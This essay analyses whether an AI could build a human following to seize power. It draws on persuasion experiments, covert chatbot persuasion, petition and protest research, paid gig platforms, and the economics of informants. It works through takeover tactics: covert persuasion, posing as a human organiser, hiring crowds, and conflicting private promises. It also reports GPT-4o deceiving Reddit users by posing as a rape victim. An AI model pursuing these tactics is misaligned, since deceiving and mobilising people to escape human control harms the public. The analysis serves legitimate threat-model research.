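In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win a £1,000 prize.

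The debaters moved opinion 8.3 percentage points more than a chat about something nonpolitical did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. Professional canvassers moved opinion 6.9 points, and the AI beat them by 5.9. When the debaters studied and practiced against the AI, the gap narrowed but did not close. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as people do. It normally sent 294 words almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Conversations with more checkable claims moved opinion more, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

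In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much, though both amounts are very small.

The effects also faded. In a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations. A campaign lasting a year would have to keep talking to its supporters. Copies of an AI could talk to millions of people at once, but it isn't yet known whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

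### Getting people to listen

The people in these experiments were paid to take part, unlike most voters. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that one campaign that used chatbots to text voters during the 2026 US midterm elections got replies from only 1.7 percent of them. Between 10 and 20 percent of those who replied kept the conversation going for an hour or more. At those rates, an AI that texted a million people would have long conversations with 1,700 to 3,400 of them.

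Tadepalli also notes that Republicans did about 90 percent of the spending on AI-generated ads, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. That is weaker evidence, because many other things affect elections and an ad isn't a conversation. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a Forethought article, Linch (2026) also gives more weight to the lack of visible real-world effects than to the experiments. Linch's best guess is that AI is currently between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in general.

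An AI that people already use every day has their attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could use that attention to change people's views. They assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up over eight weeks. The second used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The third used only the ordinary chatbot. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

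This is a problem for an AI trying to recruit followers. Open argument works, but people can decline to take part. Covert argument, which is harder to avoid, had very little effect, perhaps because users seldom brought the subject up. A shift of 1 percentage point among 10 million users would still be 100,000 people, enough to decide a close election. But people whose opinions have shifted only slightly are unlikely to risk prison for them.

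### From agreeing to acting

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

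The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign. Helping them plan when and how they would act worked better. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An AI may therefore be better at mobilizing supporters of an existing cause than at winning people over to a new one and getting them to act.

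Signing a petition in Britain is also very safe. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied a far more dangerous commitment, the 1964 Freedom Summer project, which brought mostly white students from northern colleges to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach in temporary schools. That June, members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers there. McAdam compared the application forms of 720 participants with those of 241 applicants, a quarter of the total, who withdrew.

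Everyone studied had agreed with the project strongly enough to apply, so the comparison comes close to isolating the step from opinion to risky action. Those who went belonged to more organizations, had done more civil rights work before, and had more and stronger ties to other participants. *Activism and social linkages* (Milan, 2017) quotes McAdam's later book on the project, where he writes that the volunteers were not appreciably more committed than the people who stayed at home, but that their ties to the project had put them in a better position to act on their commitment.

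The students had chosen their own friends and organizations, so some of the difference may reflect convictions the application forms didn't record. Beliefs mattered in other protests. The Black students who joined the sit-ins at segregated lunch counters in the early 1960s had unusually strong grievances and were optimistic about winning. Students who often went to church were less likely to join than those who seldom went, although activist ministers made joining more likely. Being well connected does little to bring someone into a protest unless some of those connections support it.

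### Can an AI take the place of a friend?

Friends matter in recruitment partly because they ask people to join. Walgrave and Wouters (2014) argue in *The missing link in the diffusion of protest* that networks spread behavior mainly through direct requests, and less through people watching what others do. People agree to a request from someone they know because they value the relationship and want to conform.

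Copies of an AI could ask everyone in a country to come to a protest. The request would matter to people who valued their relationship with the AI, as the users who campaigned to save GPT-4o did. But a friend who asks you to a dangerous protest usually offers to go with you, and will notice if you don't turn up. An AI can only encourage protesters from a distance, and the same is true of soldiers.

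The persuasion experiments measured opinions, petitions and small donations, so they do not show whether an AI's encouragement would be enough. The debaters and canvassers who competed with the AI were also strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

The AI could instead persuade a few people and have them ask their friends. If each recruit brings in r others on average, who do the same in turn, and r is less than 1, then

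total recruits = first recruits / (1 − r)

Suppose an AI texts 10 million people and gets the same response rate as the midterm campaign. It has long conversations with 17,000 to 34,000 of them. If one in a hundred of those joins a risky protest, the AI has 170 to 340 recruits. If r is 0.9, successive rounds of friends raise the total to between 1,700 and 3,400. If r is above 1, the movement keeps growing until no willing friends are left.

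The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, and the real figure could be much lower. More copies can enlarge the first group only until the AI has contacted everyone. After that, growth depends on how many friends the recruits have and how willing those friends are to take a risk. Copies could still help a little, for example by suggesting to recruits whom to ask and what to say.

### Hiring a crowd

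An AI with money could pay people instead of persuading them. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people to make deliveries, take photos or attend events in person, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. An agent searches profiles by skill, location and price, posts a task and pays when the person has done it. By the platform's own count, more than 776,000 people had signed up by July, as JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reported. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) points out that attackers used to find accomplices through slow channels such as dark-web forums or personal contacts, and that software can now hire people directly.

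The number of sign-ups shows how many people want work, not how much work gets done. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that a reporter who tried the site in its first two weeks earned nothing in two days. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* describes a $40 errand to collect a package that drew 30 applicants and still wasn't finished. The company's own page at the startup investor Y Combinator describes more recent projects, including data collection for robotics companies and a laundromat that an AI manages. People who accept this kind of work from an AI may still refuse to join a protest for it if they could face riot police.

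The effect of paying people to join a movement depends on what they do there. In a strike, motives hardly matter, because a payroll clerk who stays home for money leaves the same work undone as one who stays home out of conviction. Unions pay strikers so that they can afford to stay out. An AI could also hire people for tactics that require someone to be physically present, such as photographing a polling station or carrying supplies to a square.

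Payment does much more damage to legitimacy. A person paid $100 to hold a sign has mainly shown that they want the money. News of the payments could also discredit the unpaid protesters, just as news of fake supporters would. Personal ties survive payment better, because a soldier's sister is still his sister even if somebody paid her to come. But a paid crowd may not include the relatives of many soldiers.

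Repression is hardest on a hired crowd. Someone who is there only for the money will stay while

daily pay > chance of arrest × cost of being arrested

If being arrested is as bad for someone as losing $20,000, and the chance of arrest is 1 percent a day, the AI must pay that person more than $200 a day to protest. If the police raise the chance to 10 percent, it must pay more than $2,000. For a crowd of 100,000, the minimum daily cost rises from $20 million to $200 million. Protesters who believe in the cause also weigh the danger, but their belief gives them a reason to stay without being paid. The regime can also pay hired protesters to inform on whoever hired them.

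### Whom do the followers think they serve?

An AI could avoid some suspicion by posing as a human organizer. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o argue with users of a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The users did not know they were talking to an AI. Its accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim and a trauma counselor, and ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing people's minds. The deception was part of what made the AI effective.

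People who joined a movement this way could still be sincere. A tenant who marches against evictions has a real grievance, whoever sent the invitation. A large crowd of such tenants is good evidence that people are angry about evictions, but not that they want an AI to govern them. If they learned that an AI had organized the march, many might keep protesting evictions but reject the AI, which would then lose control of the movement it had built.

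It is less clear how much an AI would lose by being open about what it is. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which policy messages were just as persuasive when labeled as written by AI, and most participants believed the labels. But people can accept an argument and still object to how it was delivered. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which asked 1,800 people in the United States and Britain to evaluate AI campaigning, reports that they judged campaigns less favorably both for trying to persuade and for using AI.

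Studies also differ on whether a chatbot persuades less when people know that it is trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing this intent made the chatbot less persuasive on British policy questions. *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested conspiracy beliefs, detected no such loss. It estimated that a warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 1.8 points, but the data were compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of 2.5. People who got the warning still lowered their belief by 9.1 points, so a loss of 6 would be large, and the two results may be closer than they look.

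None of these experiments asked people to help an AI take power. Someone may accept a chatbot's argument about paying college athletes but be horrified by the idea of obeying the chatbot. Some people would probably follow an AI knowingly, especially if they distrusted their politicians even more. They would be more dependable than deceived followers in one respect, because a journalist couldn't drive them away by revealing that an AI was in charge. But there would probably be fewer of them, and they would have to explain their choice to relatives and colleagues who might see them as traitors.

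### The price of real followers

Followers who know an AI's plans can also report them. If each of n recruits has an independent chance p of going to the authorities, the chance that the plans stay secret is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1 percent, that chance is about 37 percent for 1,000 recruits and less than 1 percent for 5,000. An open movement does not have to hide its existence, so the risk of informants matters less for a march than for a coup. But even an open movement has some plans it wants to keep from the police, and anyone, including a police officer, can join it.

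Recruits will also want something in return. The women at the Gdańsk shipyard refused a deal that their leaders had accepted, and an AI's followers could do the same. Its copies might try to keep everyone happy by privately promising tenants lower rents and landlords higher ones. That could work while the followers stayed at home, but if they met at a protest, they could compare messages and discover the conflicting promises.

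The AI could reduce these problems by recruiting fewer people, hiring them for single tasks or telling them less. But it would then have fewer people willing to strike for months or return to a protest after a shooting. The most useful recruits would also be the hardest to control. For example, an engineer who can shut down a power station for the AI can also cut off electricity to its data centers.
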